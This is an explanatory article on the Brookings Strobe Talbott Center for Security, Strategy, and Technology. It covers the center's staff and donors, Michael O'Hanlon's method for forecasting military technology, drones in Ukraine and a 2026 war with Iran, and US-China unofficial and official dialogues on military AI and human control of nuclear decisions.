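# The Brookings Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology and its work on military AI

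## What the center is, who works there and who pays for it

The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology is a research center within the Foreign Policy program of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its scholars study American strategy, the armed forces, alliances, arms control and non-state armed groups, and some write about artificial intelligence as part of that work. Brookings takes no institutional positions, so a paper from the center represents the views of the people who wrote it.

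### Its place in Brookings

The Talbott Center is part of Foreign Policy, one of five research programs at Brookings. Brookings groups the center's work under three themes. "American leadership" covers grand strategy and alliances, including whether the strategy the United States has followed since the Second World War still suits it. "National security" covers defense budgets, war planning, deterrence, nuclear weapons, outer space and cyberspace. "Transnational threats" covers terrorists, rebels and criminal networks. AI has no theme of its own and falls mostly under national security, where scholars study how new technology will change military operations and the competition with Russia and China. The center's scholars who write about AI tend to be specialists in war who also study missiles and submarines.

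Their writing repeatedly uses three terms from diplomacy. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, whether binding or voluntary. A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading another state but does not limit its weapons, such as notifying a rival or exchanging information. A Track II dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between experts from two countries, while Track I talks are between their governments.

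Two other parts of Brookings are easy to confuse with the center because they publish on related subjects and share people with it. One is the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative, which Brookings set up in 2018 to work across the whole institution. Brookings' *About AIET* describes it as drawing on scholars from all five programs, and its subjects range from labor markets to technical standards. The other is the John L. Thornton China Center, which, like the Talbott Center, is part of the Foreign Policy program and studies China's politics, economy and foreign relations. Brookings lists the Thornton and Talbott centers separately, among seven centers whose AI work the AIET Initiative is supposed to connect. A paper on China's military AI could come from any of the three, and Brookings' unofficial talks on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing drew on more than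 one of them.

### Earlier names and the Knight gift

Brookings has run its defense research under several names. Peter Singer, who wrote books on military robots and cyberwar, directed the 21st Century Defense Initiative and then its successor, the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence. The defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon was also part of the successor center. Coursalytics' *Michael O'Hanlon*, an older biography in a course catalog, also lists him as co-director of a "Security and Strategy team". By 2021 the center was called the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, and O'Hanlon ran it.

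Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike and a Brookings trustee, then gave $15 million to the Foreign Policy program. Brookings called it the largest commitment an individual had ever made to one of its research programs. The gift endowed the Philip H. Knight Chair in Defense and Strategy, first held by O'Hanlon, and was to support the center for five years. In the same announcement, Brookings renamed the center after Strobe Talbott, its previous president.

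The announcement is undated, so the year has to be inferred. John Allen speaks in it as president of Brookings, an office he held from late 2017 until June 2022. O'Hanlon's curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Michael E. O'Hanlon* (2021), already includes both the Talbott name and the Knight Chair, and its file name is dated October 12, 2021. Donor records are also consistent with a 2021 announcement. In its list for July to December 2021, Brookings (2022) put Knight alone in the top band, for contributions of $2 million and above.

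The center was most likely renamed in 2021, no later than mid-October. A file name is weak evidence for a particular day, but Allen's departure rules out any date after June 2022. *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence* (2021), by Melanie Sisson, a scholar at the center, came out in November 2021 with a biography that still gives the old name, probably because nobody had updated it. Stand Together's event biography, *Michael O'Hanlon*, also uses the old name while saying that O'Hanlon "will be" the first Knight Chair, so the old name and the news of his appointment overlapped for a while. In September 2022 the center held its first annual Knight Forum on Geopolitics, on the war in Ukraine, under the Talbott name, according to Brookings' *Annual Report 2022* (2022). An October 2023 news release about a new scholar also uses the new name, but that doesn't mean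 the change happened in 2023.

### Why Talbott's name suits it

Talbott spent his working life on arms control, first as a reporter and then as a diplomat. While he was a student at Oxford, *Time* magazine asked him to help translate the leaked memoirs of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and he stayed at the magazine for 21 years, writing mostly about Soviet-American relations. His books from that period describe in detail how governments agree, or fail to agree, to limit their weapons. *Endgame* (1979) covers the negotiation of the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear forces. *Deadly Gambits* (1984) describes how officials in the Reagan administration fought each other over arms control at least as hard as they bargained with Moscow. *The Master of the Game* (1988) is about the negotiator Paul Nitze.

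President Bill Clinton, who had shared a house with Strobe Talbott at Oxford, brought him into the State Department, where he became deputy secretary in 1994. Talbott designed the administration's policy toward Russia and the other former Soviet states. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, he also led the American side of the Track I (official government-to-government) talks that followed, according to ABC News' *Strobe Talbott, former Time magazine reporter and deputy secretary of state* (2026), an Associated Press obituary. Washington wanted India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. India never did, but relations between the two countries recovered. Talbott was president of Brookings from 2002 to 2017. He died on November 26, 2026, aged 80.

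### Who writes on technology

O'Hanlon still directs the center and is also director of research for the whole Foreign Policy program. He trained in physics and engineering, analyzed defense budgets at the Congressional Budget Office from 1989 to 1994, and wrote the center's long-range forecasts of military technology. His Brookings profile, *Michael O'Hanlon*, discloses that he sat on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board from 2021 to 2025 and consulted for an organization called Forum AI in the spring of 2026.

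Sisson is the other resident scholar who matters most for AI. Brookings' *Experts*, the center's list, did not include her in January 2026. But her own profile, Brookings' *Melanie W. Sisson*, still listed her as a senior fellow in the Talbott Center in the middle of that year, so the omission does not show that she left. Her subjects include defense uses of emerging technology, though her current work is on American nuclear strategy. Before Brookings she was vice president of analysis at Govini, a startup selling AI for national security.

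The January list has 19 experts, and 12 of them are nonresident, which generally means that their main job is elsewhere. Most of the others who write on technology are nonresident. Sarah Kreps is a political scientist at Cornell who works on drones and AI. Caitlin Talmadge studies how wars between nuclear powers escalate, Jaganath Sankaran studies missiles and missile defense, and Jaclyn Kerr studies cyber and information conflict. Tom Stefanick has written on AI and undersea warfare. Colin Kahl joined as the Sydney Stein, Jr. Scholar in October 2023, after two years as the Pentagon's top policy official. Brookings (2023) announced that he would study emerging technologies and deterrence, among other things. By January 2026, Kahl was a nonresident senior fellow and Philip Gordon had the Stein title. The center also hosts serving officers for a year at a time. The two on the January list were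 a colonel in the U.S. Air Force and a colonel in Japan's Air Self-Defense Force.

The resident group working on military AI is small, though for a time the AIET Initiative partly compensated for this. Chris Meserole, a Foreign Policy fellow, was the initiative's deputy director and later its director. Jessica Brandt was both its policy director and a fellow in the Talbott Center. Both have left Brookings. Elham Tabassi became director in March 2025. She came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, where she was lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework. Brookings (2025) placed her in the Global Economy and Development program, so the initiative's director is no longer in the same program as the center. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Foreign Policy fellow in the initiative who studies AI and the information space, remains a link between the two.

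The initiative's best-known security research in those years was about political control. In *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism* (2019), a Foreign Policy paper, Alina Polyakova and Meserole contrasted China's expensive system of surveillance and censorship with Russia's cheaper mix of legal intimidation and information manipulation, and argued that both were spreading abroad. Brandt worked on foreign interference, disinformation, and what new technologies mean for liberal democracies.

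### Money and independence

Brookings relies largely on gifts and grants, and reporters have been asking for more than a decade what the donors get in return. In September 2014 Eric Lipton, Brooke Williams and Nicholas Confessore reported in *The New York Times* that foreign governments were paying for research at American think tanks. Qatar had pledged Brookings $14.8 million over four years, and Brookings ran a center in Doha, the Qatari capital. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow there, told the reporters he had learned at his job interview that he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers. He said readers of the Doha papers were not getting the whole story, though he did not call the papers false. Martin Indyk, who then headed the Foreign Policy program, replied that Brookings' business was to influence policy through independent scholarship. Two years later Lipton and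 Williams reported on corporate donors, including the home builder Lennar, which gave Brookings money while promoting a large development in San Francisco. Brookings denied that donors shaped its findings.

Qatar came up again in 2022, when an FBI agent's court filing alleged that Brookings' president, the retired Marine general John Allen, had secretly lobbied the White House for Qatar in June 2017, when Saudi Arabia and its allies were blockading the country, and had later misled investigators. Allen denied wrongdoing. Brookings put him on leave and told its staff that the institution itself was not under investigation. He resigned on June 12, 2022, according to *Brookings Institution*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Early in 2023 the Justice Department closed the inquiry without charges, his lawyer said. Allen is also part of the center's intellectual history because he popularized the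 word "hyperwar" for combat that AI speeds up. But the alleged lobbying took place before he became president, and nobody alleged that he had altered a Brookings paper.

Amy Liu, the interim president who followed, promised to set new standards for reviewing research and update the policies that protect its independence. Brookings also publishes lists of its donors, in part because House of Representatives rules require witnesses before congressional committees to disclose certain federal and foreign government money. The lists group donors by how much they gave. Under the policy printed with the list for July to December 2025, Brookings does not grant anonymity to corporations, corporate foundations or governments, and decides other requests case by case. Some private donors remain anonymous, including two who gave between $1 million and $2 million in that half year.

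Firms with a stake in military AI give to Brookings. In the second half of 2021, Google gave between $250,000 and $499,999, while Microsoft and Meta each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. The arms makers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Leonardo DRS each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. The U.S. Air Force also gave, as did the governments of Norway and Denmark and Taiwan's representative office in Washington. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, Amazon and Sweden's foreign ministry each gave between $500,000 and $999,999, according to Brookings' *Honor Roll 2025 Fiscal Year* (2026). Amazon and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, each gave in the same range over the following six months. Knight was in the top band in both periods.

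The lists do not show what each contribution was used for. Amazon's gift may have paid for work on schools or labor markets. Knight's recent contributions could be installments of the $15 million or new money, and if his five years of support began in 2021, they end around now. The endowed chair in his gift allows more independence than the five-year support, because the chair is funded whatever its holder writes, while a donor can decline to renew fixed-term support.

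These facts establish a possible conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to the Pentagon, so a Brookings scholar who urges the armed forces to adopt AI faster is recommending something that donors to Brookings would like to sell. Showing that money changed the research would take different evidence, such as a suppressed paper, a rewritten conclusion or testimony like Ali's. Ali's account comes closest, but it is one man's recollection about the Doha center. The *Times* investigations were published years before the Knight gift and covered other parts of Brookings. None of these episodes includes an allegation that a donor altered a Talbott Center paper on AI.

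Funders can also influence research without editing a draft, by choosing which questions to fund. Between 2018 and 2024 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave Brookings about $3.3 million in grants under the heading of international peace and security. The Ford Foundation gave the Foreign Policy program $1.2 million between 2021 and 2025 to develop American responses to "Chinese actions that threaten American interests". Scholars on such a grant can reach any conclusion about the responses, but they start from the grant's premise that the threats exist.

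## How its scholars forecast changes in military technology

In the 1990s, American defense analysts argued over whether a "revolution in military affairs" had begun. Computers, sensors and guided bombs had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, and some analysts concluded that countries would fall dangerously behind unless they rebuilt their forces around these technologies. They compared the moment to the 1930s and 1940s, which produced the blitzkrieg, carrier warfare and the atomic bomb. Settling that argument requires a standard for how much change counts as a revolution, and Brookings authors have used at least three.

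### Robots and hyperwar

In *Wired for War* (2009), Peter Singer argued that earlier revolutions had changed how armies fight, by making weapons faster or more destructive, while robots change who fights and who makes the decisions. Judged by these changes in people's roles, the revolution was under way in Iraq and Afghanistan, even though tanks and manned jets stayed in service. Singer assumed that robots would keep getting cheaper and more capable, as computers had. He also assumed that distance changes behavior, since a pilot who flies a drone from another continent runs no physical risk and leaders may go to war more readily when they risk no pilots. Operators who cannot keep up with their machines, he argued, end up approving or vetoing the machines' recommendations.

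John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain judged military change by its speed. They wrote about "hyperwar" in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, in July 2017, a few months before Allen became president of Brookings. They expected machine vision, fast networks, swarming and small, powerful computers to combine, resulting in "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the work of waging war. A 2018 article from the institute added that AI would upset the traditional calculation of military power.

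The argument also depends on the premise that competition will lead both sides to remove people from decisions, because once one side lets software decide, an opponent who waits for human approval will act too late. That is plausible for shooting down a missile, when a crew has seconds, but much less plausible for deciding whether to attack a port, when a staff may have days.

### O'Hanlon's method

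Michael O'Hanlon set a harder standard. O'Hanlon (2018), in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, a paper from the Foreign Policy program, calls change revolutionary if it makes old weapons, tactics and ways of operating obsolete while making new ones possible. He then avoids judging warfare as a whole. He divides military technology into 39 areas, in four groups: sensors; computers and communications; vehicles and missiles, with their engines and fuels; and other weapons and technologies. Of these, 29 come from a book he published in 2000. The ten new ones include AI and big data, offensive cyber operations, and quantum computing. (His summary chart has only 38 rows, because it omits long-range kinetic-energy weapons, one of the original 29.)

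Each area gets one of three grades for the expected change between 2020 and 2040:

- **Moderate:** performance improves by a few percent, or at most a couple of tens of percent.
- **High:** forces can do a task far better than before, perhaps by 50 to 100 percent.
- **Revolutionary:** forces can do important battlefield tasks that they cannot now even attempt.

O'Hanlon calls the grades "subjective and somewhat imprecise". An improvement of a third, for instance, falls between the lower two grades. A bigger problem is that the top grade requires only that a technology perform a new task, while his general definition also requires that it make old weapons obsolete. Drones met the requirement for the top grade but not the general definition.

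He reaches a grade in three steps. He starts with physics to find the limits of what is possible. Then he reads the engineering and defense literature to see what laboratories are working on. Finally, he takes his estimates to specialists, including some at the national weapons laboratories. He looks 20 years ahead because many weapons take about that long to develop, which means much of what forces will use in 2040 is already in research.

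Radar shows how much the first step can settle. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides whatever lies beyond the horizon. By the Pythagorean theorem, the distance to the horizon is roughly the square root of the Earth's diameter times the radar's altitude. With a diameter of about 8,000 miles, that gives:

horizon in miles ≈ √(8,000 × altitude) ≈ 90 × √altitude

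Because of the Earth's curvature, an aircraft 9 miles up can detect a ship up to about 270 miles away, and a satellite 400 miles up can cover about 1,800 miles. The atmosphere bends radar enough to add as much as 30 percent to these distances at some wavelengths, but better electronics will not add much more.

O'Hanlon's forecast for biological weapons detectors shows how he uses evidence to grade a technology. A detector needs direct contact with a pathogen to identify it, so it could not spot anthrax from a distant aircraft. The literature offered some hope, because reading DNA quickly makes identification partly a computing problem. But a prototype from the Department of Homeland Security took up to 15 minutes to recognize a fairly narrow range of pathogens at close range. A device from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory could search for thousands of organisms, but it took 24 hours.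 O'Hanlon concluded that progress would be "moderate or moderately fast, rather than revolutionary". The evidence supports that conclusion, though "moderately fast" is not one of his grades.

### What he expects by 2040

O'Hanlon thinks that computers and robotics were the only fields to see revolutionary change between 2000 and 2020. He expects both to keep changing quickly, and AI and big data to join them.

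His evidence on computing is the strongest. A chip held several thousand transistors around 1970, about 10 million in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015. He argues that even if that growth slows, plenty of existing capacity is still unused.

He also rates the odds of major breakthroughs in AI as high, but on less evidence. The Pentagon's annual spending on AI, big data, quantum computing and related work rose from $5.6 billion in 2012 to $7.4 billion in 2017, and its Project Maven was training software to identify objects in images. But spending measures effort, not technical progress, and Maven was only one program. The paper also predates the spread of large language models. The AI it describes recognizes images, combines data from many sensors and steers robots.

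Robotics had a longer record. The Pentagon owned some 20,000 unmanned vehicles, and a quadcopter with a range of about a kilometer cost hundreds of dollars. O'Hanlon expected swarms of small machines to share information and attack where defenses were weakest, with some getting through almost any defense. He borrowed the word "hyperwar" for this, and agreed with Allen and Husain that militaries would be tempted to take people out of many decisions for the sake of speed.

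In an essay for another series, Brookings' *The role of AI in future warfare*, he worked out what such a swarm might do. In his example, Russia wants to keep NATO ships out of Riga, where the approach is about 40 miles wide. A line across it with one armed underwater robot per mile would take 40 robots. Several lines, with spares, would take 200 to 500 and cost no more than several hundred million dollars, which Russia could afford. The estimate assumes that the robots could find their targets with little communication, which depends on better AI.

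O'Hanlon gives more weight to America's weaknesses in cyber operations than to its weapons. A 2017 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that almost no major U.S. weapons system had computers that anyone could confidently vouch for. An enemy might disable networks just long enough to win the opening phase of a war.

He expects little dramatic change in most sensors. Water blocks radar and nearly all light, and sonar is a mature technology. He mentions quantum computing mainly to doubt the claim that it could find a submarine by analyzing its surface wake. That would require a calm sea, a submarine on a steady course, and sensors that survive attack.

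### Can the grades be wrong?

The main objection to these forecasts is that broad grades are hard to disprove. O'Hanlon wrote that the sum of these changes "may or may not add up to a revolution", and no event before 2040 could contradict that. Predicted dates can also be pushed back. In his 2018 paper, O'Hanlon cited General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the United States could be about a decade from being able to build a robot that decides on its own whom to kill. Four years later, O'Hanlon wrote that this ability was probably still close to a decade away.

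O'Hanlon's *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018) compares the 29 forecast grades from his 2000 book with what happened. He changed ten of them.

| Grade forecast in 2000 | Areas | Grade unchanged in 2018 | Grade changed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 (computer hardware and software) | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate; robotics up to revolutionary |
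| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Radar and radio sensors, and missiles, up to high |

O'Hanlon sees this as vindicating his caution, and on the large question he is right. But by his own marking he got 19 of 29 forecasts right, and predicting "moderate" change in every area would have got 24. That approach would have missed computers, which mattered more than most of the other areas put together. None of his eight "high" forecasts was correct, so a "high" grade in the 2018 forecast deserves little confidence.

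O'Hanlon's most revealing correction concerns robotics. He had looked at technologies one at a time, so he underestimated what would happen when small computers, sensors and aircraft were combined. He also underestimated how hard the wars after September 11 would push the armed forces to use them. Drones earned the top grade by doing new things, but the same paper calls them important but confined to niches and says they generally did not displace older systems.

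The method works better for ruling out predicted advances. In ChinaTalk's interview *War in Taiwan*, O'Hanlon recalled predictions from the 1990s that new sensors would make the oceans transparent and that the Army would have vehicles crossing rough ground at 125 miles per hour by 2010. He had good reason, based on physics and the engineering literature, to reject both, and a single working vehicle could have proved him wrong about the second. Going through a fixed list also makes it harder to build a case from only the few most exciting technologies.

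O'Hanlon later narrowed the claim. In Defense News (2021), he wrote that a true revolution was more likely in the next 20 years than in the last 20, but he doubted it would be on the scale of the Second World War's. He noted that nuclear weapons would still deter the largest wars and that precision strike was already some 30 years old. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, published in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he added that any revolution before 2040 would come from digital technology. He argued that the United States did not have to be first with every offensive weapon but had to be able to survive a disabling first blow.

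### Ukraine

Analysts have disagreed about Ukraine in much the same terms. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that drones had transformed the battlefield but had not caused a revolution. Most still had human pilots, they did not work together in broad networks, and their small size kept their effects local. Mandle (2025), writing for the Army War College's online journal, thought drones might become revolutionary if armies adopted full autonomy. In April 2026, a Carnegie Endowment paper concluded that the trends in Ukraine, taken together, did meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs. Two years of rapid innovation explain some of the difference between the CNAS and Carnegie findings.

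O'Hanlon took a position between them in a podcast in August 2026. According to Laird's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (2026), he said the war had "revolutionized the close fight". Cheap drones had taken over much of artillery's work, and almost nothing could move unseen along a 600-mile front. But he attributed this to the front standing still for years, which let both sides fill the air above it with drones. A war in Korea, with its fortified border, could look similar, but a fast-moving war in the Baltic states might not.

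O'Hanlon's 2018 forecast was clearly right about cheap robotics and the threat of jamming, but less accurate about AI. He had expected machines that communicate with each other and choose when to strike, but in early 2024 Ukraine and Russia were mostly using large numbers of drones, each steered by a person.

The forecast also described armies' willingness to change as harder to predict than technology. A later example is the decision by the U.S. Army's acting chief, General Chris LaNeve, to turn a new drone battalion into an airborne infantry unit. O'Hanlon was concerned by the decision, though Laird reports that he did not claim to know LaNeve's reasons.

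### The 2026 war with Iran

The argument that AI is now central to American operations starts with the volume of fire. JINSA, a Washington think tank, reports that U.S. and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 Iranian drones, and it credits the United States with a long and highly effective air campaign. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at Carnegie, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenses refined in Ukraine, many of them using AI, had gone into service in the Gulf and would probably spread quickly around the world. Crews probably could not have sorted that many targets without a great deal of software. But Kofman's remark shows only that AI was in use, and gives little indication of how much worse the defense would have been without it.

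The evidence is better that AI did not change the outcome. In June, Brookings' *Ukraine, Iran, and the strains on Russian and American power* (2026) described the United States as trapped in a costly war after failing to win quickly. Dozens of drones, perhaps hundreds, had hit infrastructure in Arab states, and some had killed Americans at military sites. In *The end of the American way of war?*, a Brookings essay, Talmadge and Karlin (2026) argue that bases and surface ships close to an enemy are no longer reliably safe. They recommend spreading out and hardening the bases, rebuilding munitions stocks, and buying more attack submarines and expendable unmanned systems. The faster decisions that hyperwar promised would not protect exposed bases or replace used munitions.

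AI can be central to how a military fights without much changing the war's outcome. O'Hanlon made a similar point about Kosovo in 1999, when enthusiasts expected NATO's air power to intimidate Serbian forces easily. Aircraft that stayed above 15,000 feet for safety struggled to find small units under the clouds, and the enthusiasts also misjudged the politics.

### Cartels and militias

O'Hanlon's grades measure change mainly for advanced militaries, so they can miss what a technology does for other groups. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies criminal and insurgent groups at the center, has followed Mexican cartels' use of armed drones. Hezbollah has attacked Israeli troops with explosive drones steered through fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, and Kofman told the *Inquirer* that fighters in Mali had taken up similar weapons. O'Hanlon notes in his essay on Riga that drug traffickers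 could already build low-lying boats with a 10-ton payload for under $1 million each, and that making them autonomous would not be a major leap.

A cheap quadcopter carrying a grenade is only a modest improvement to what the U.S. Air Force can already do, but it lets a cartel that has never had an air force attack from above. Because the cartel could not attempt that task before, the drone is for the cartel a revolution, the top grade, as O'Hanlon defines it.

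## Unofficial and official talks with China on AI

Faster weapons leave commanders less time to find out whether an attack was deliberate. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American cyber diplomat and a nonresident fellow at Brookings' Thornton China Center, described the danger that an aircraft goes down, or an air-defense system with some AI in it malfunctions, and nobody can explain to the other government what happened. Low trust makes this worse because each side suspects the other of fielding the technology before it is ready.

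American and Chinese experts have discussed such cases unofficially since October 2019 in the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on AI and National Security. Brookings' Foreign Policy program convenes the dialogue with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, has been the Talbott Center's main link to the dialogue. Edelman and Ryan Hass, the director of the Thornton China Center, also take part.

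### How the dialogue works

Chris Meserole helped start the talks while he was at Brookings. In a January 2025 webinar, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), he said he did so because he worried that Washington and Beijing would each build up military AI in response to the other, with no channel for explaining their intentions. He also thought it best to start with two countries, because norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between the superpowers and then spread to other countries. Qian Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings proposed the talks to a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a forum in July 2019.

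The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded, have funded the dialogue. By January 2025 the teams had held 11 rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Nearly 30 Chinese experts had contributed, though not all attended every meeting. The teams planned another round for Munich the following month.

In Brookings' July 2026 podcast *From Geneva*, Edelman says participants in unofficial talks can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability". Officials, who have no time for hundred-hour discussions or 50-page studies, can then take up the ideas or ignore them.

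Privacy helped the dialogue. The teams published nothing about it for the first few years, and Meserole thought that dinners and side conversations did a lot to build trust. He especially valued an exchange of memos in which each team described how it thought AI systems fail. Planners in either country have a reason to rush and skip safeguards if they believe the other side doesn't understand these failures. The memos removed that reason, at least for the people who read them.

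The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover Institution's war-gaming program, began with simple hypotheticals, including one about AI and nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI error from escalating a conventional war. The scenarios each side proposed also tended to show which dangers worried it most.

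The participants' independence also limits them. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' uses of AI differed, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. Qian said the talks also became harder whenever new sanctions were imposed.

### Three understandings and two glossaries

In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the teams had reached three understandings:

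- AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rules of distinction (attack fighters, not civilians) and proportionality (civilian harm must not be excessive for the military gain).
- These weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- People must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The nuclear point is the most specific. The oversight point leaves much undefined, because a person can oversee a weapon by watching a screen without having a real chance to stop it.

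Vague wording was one reason the teams built glossaries. They had found that they lacked shared definitions for basic terms. Qian said they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work. The Brookings and CISS teams instead wrote separate glossaries, so that readers could compare the definitions and neither side had to accept the other's. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the terms, said the aim was to understand why the two sides define them differently.

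The American list of terms, Brookings (2024), came out in August 2024. It is unofficial but draws on U.S. government publications where possible. The team added nine terms in March 2025, including "loss of control" and "strategic stability", and added "dual-use technology" in January 2026.

This work matters because the United States and China have defined terms such as "autonomous weapons system" differently. The American glossary uses a Pentagon definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them. China used a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks. It listed five characteristics, including the absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started.

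If both governments promised never to deploy autonomous weapons systems, the American definition would ban a drone that finds and attacks radars by itself under an operator's watch, while the Chinese definition would allow it because the operator can call it off. Both governments could keep their word while only the United States gave anything up. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop, so a ban on only such weapons would require militaries to give up almost nothing.

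Even with a common definition, compliance would be hard to check. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar in the dialogue, said that governments had spent years on norms for cyberspace and ended up accusing each other of violations, because behavior there is hard to verify. A drone's autonomy is similarly hard to verify because it is in the software.

### The official track

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023. Two months later, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024), which Hass co-wrote, proposed human control of nuclear weapons as an early goal.

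The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI while the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressure". Hass later called the effort "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which had left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

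The delegations didn't match either. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. (Mark MacCarthy is a nonresident fellow in Brookings' Governance Studies program, which is separate from Foreign Policy, and Carl Schonander is a consultant.)

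When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the clearest result of Biden-era diplomacy on AI.

Official talks returned to the agenda in May 2026, when President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. The Track II teams had spent most of their time on what the two militaries might do to each other, but the new official agenda began with threats from third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander call the turning point for the revival Anthropic's announcement in April that its Claude Mythos model could find previously unknown flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would work on keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. Hass thought that AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were the most pressing subject. Edelman added biological terrorism,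 though he wasn't sure that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive.

In September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

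The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has "AI" in both places. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI, so the difference is probably harmless. But the term usually means systems that exceed human abilities, and an official could use that meaning as an excuse not to report a failure of ordinary military software.

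Brookings discussed the agreement at an online event on October 6. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Thornton China Center, suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each side passes on limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. He thought an official dialogue mattered because Chinese participants need approval from the top, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate.

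Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described is much broader than the nuclear statement but far less precise. Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

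A requirement that a human be "involved" is easy to meet. Under the American glossary's entry on "meaningful human control", an operator must make an informed decision, with enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, using a weapon that engineers have tested and the operator has trained on. An officer who approves a computer's targets every few seconds is involved in the decision but doesn't meet that standard. Brookings held another online event days later, on November 23, about the next steps for the dialogue and the incident channel.

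### Did the unofficial talks influence the official ones?

Kahl said at the January 2025 webinar that the teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle in the Lima statement. Forrest made the strongest claim for the dialogue, saying that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

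Forrest's version is hard to accept. The two sides have parallel glossaries rather than a common one, and the American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions. The American glossary appeared less than three months before the Lima meeting, but the teams had already reported their nuclear understanding in April. Forrest also paid for the work, so he had a reason to think well of it.

Kahl claimed less, and the order of events is at least consistent with some influence. But the United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only China's decision to join the statement needs explaining. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government favored the policy for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If that's right, the dialogue may have helped Chinese officials see that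 such a statement was possible, without changing what either military planned to do. Neither Kahl nor Forrest offered stronger evidence, such as a Chinese official's account of using the teams' work or a draft that borrowed their wording.

In May 2026 a Brookings commentary recommended an emergency hotline, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026). Four months later the US and Chinese governments agreed to a similar channel for incidents. It is unclear whether the commentary influenced them, because Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and officials could easily have thought of the idea themselves.

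### The case against talking

Skeptics complain that the talks are a ritual and that they help China. The 2024 meeting in Geneva supports both complaints. The Carnegie Endowment, which favors some dialogue, concedes that the meeting achieved no meaningful progress and that the Chinese delegation mainly wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Further talks could give Beijing more chances to ask for advanced chips in return for promises about safety, a trade that Carnegie says Washington should refuse. The two sides also disclose unequal amounts. Schneider said that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

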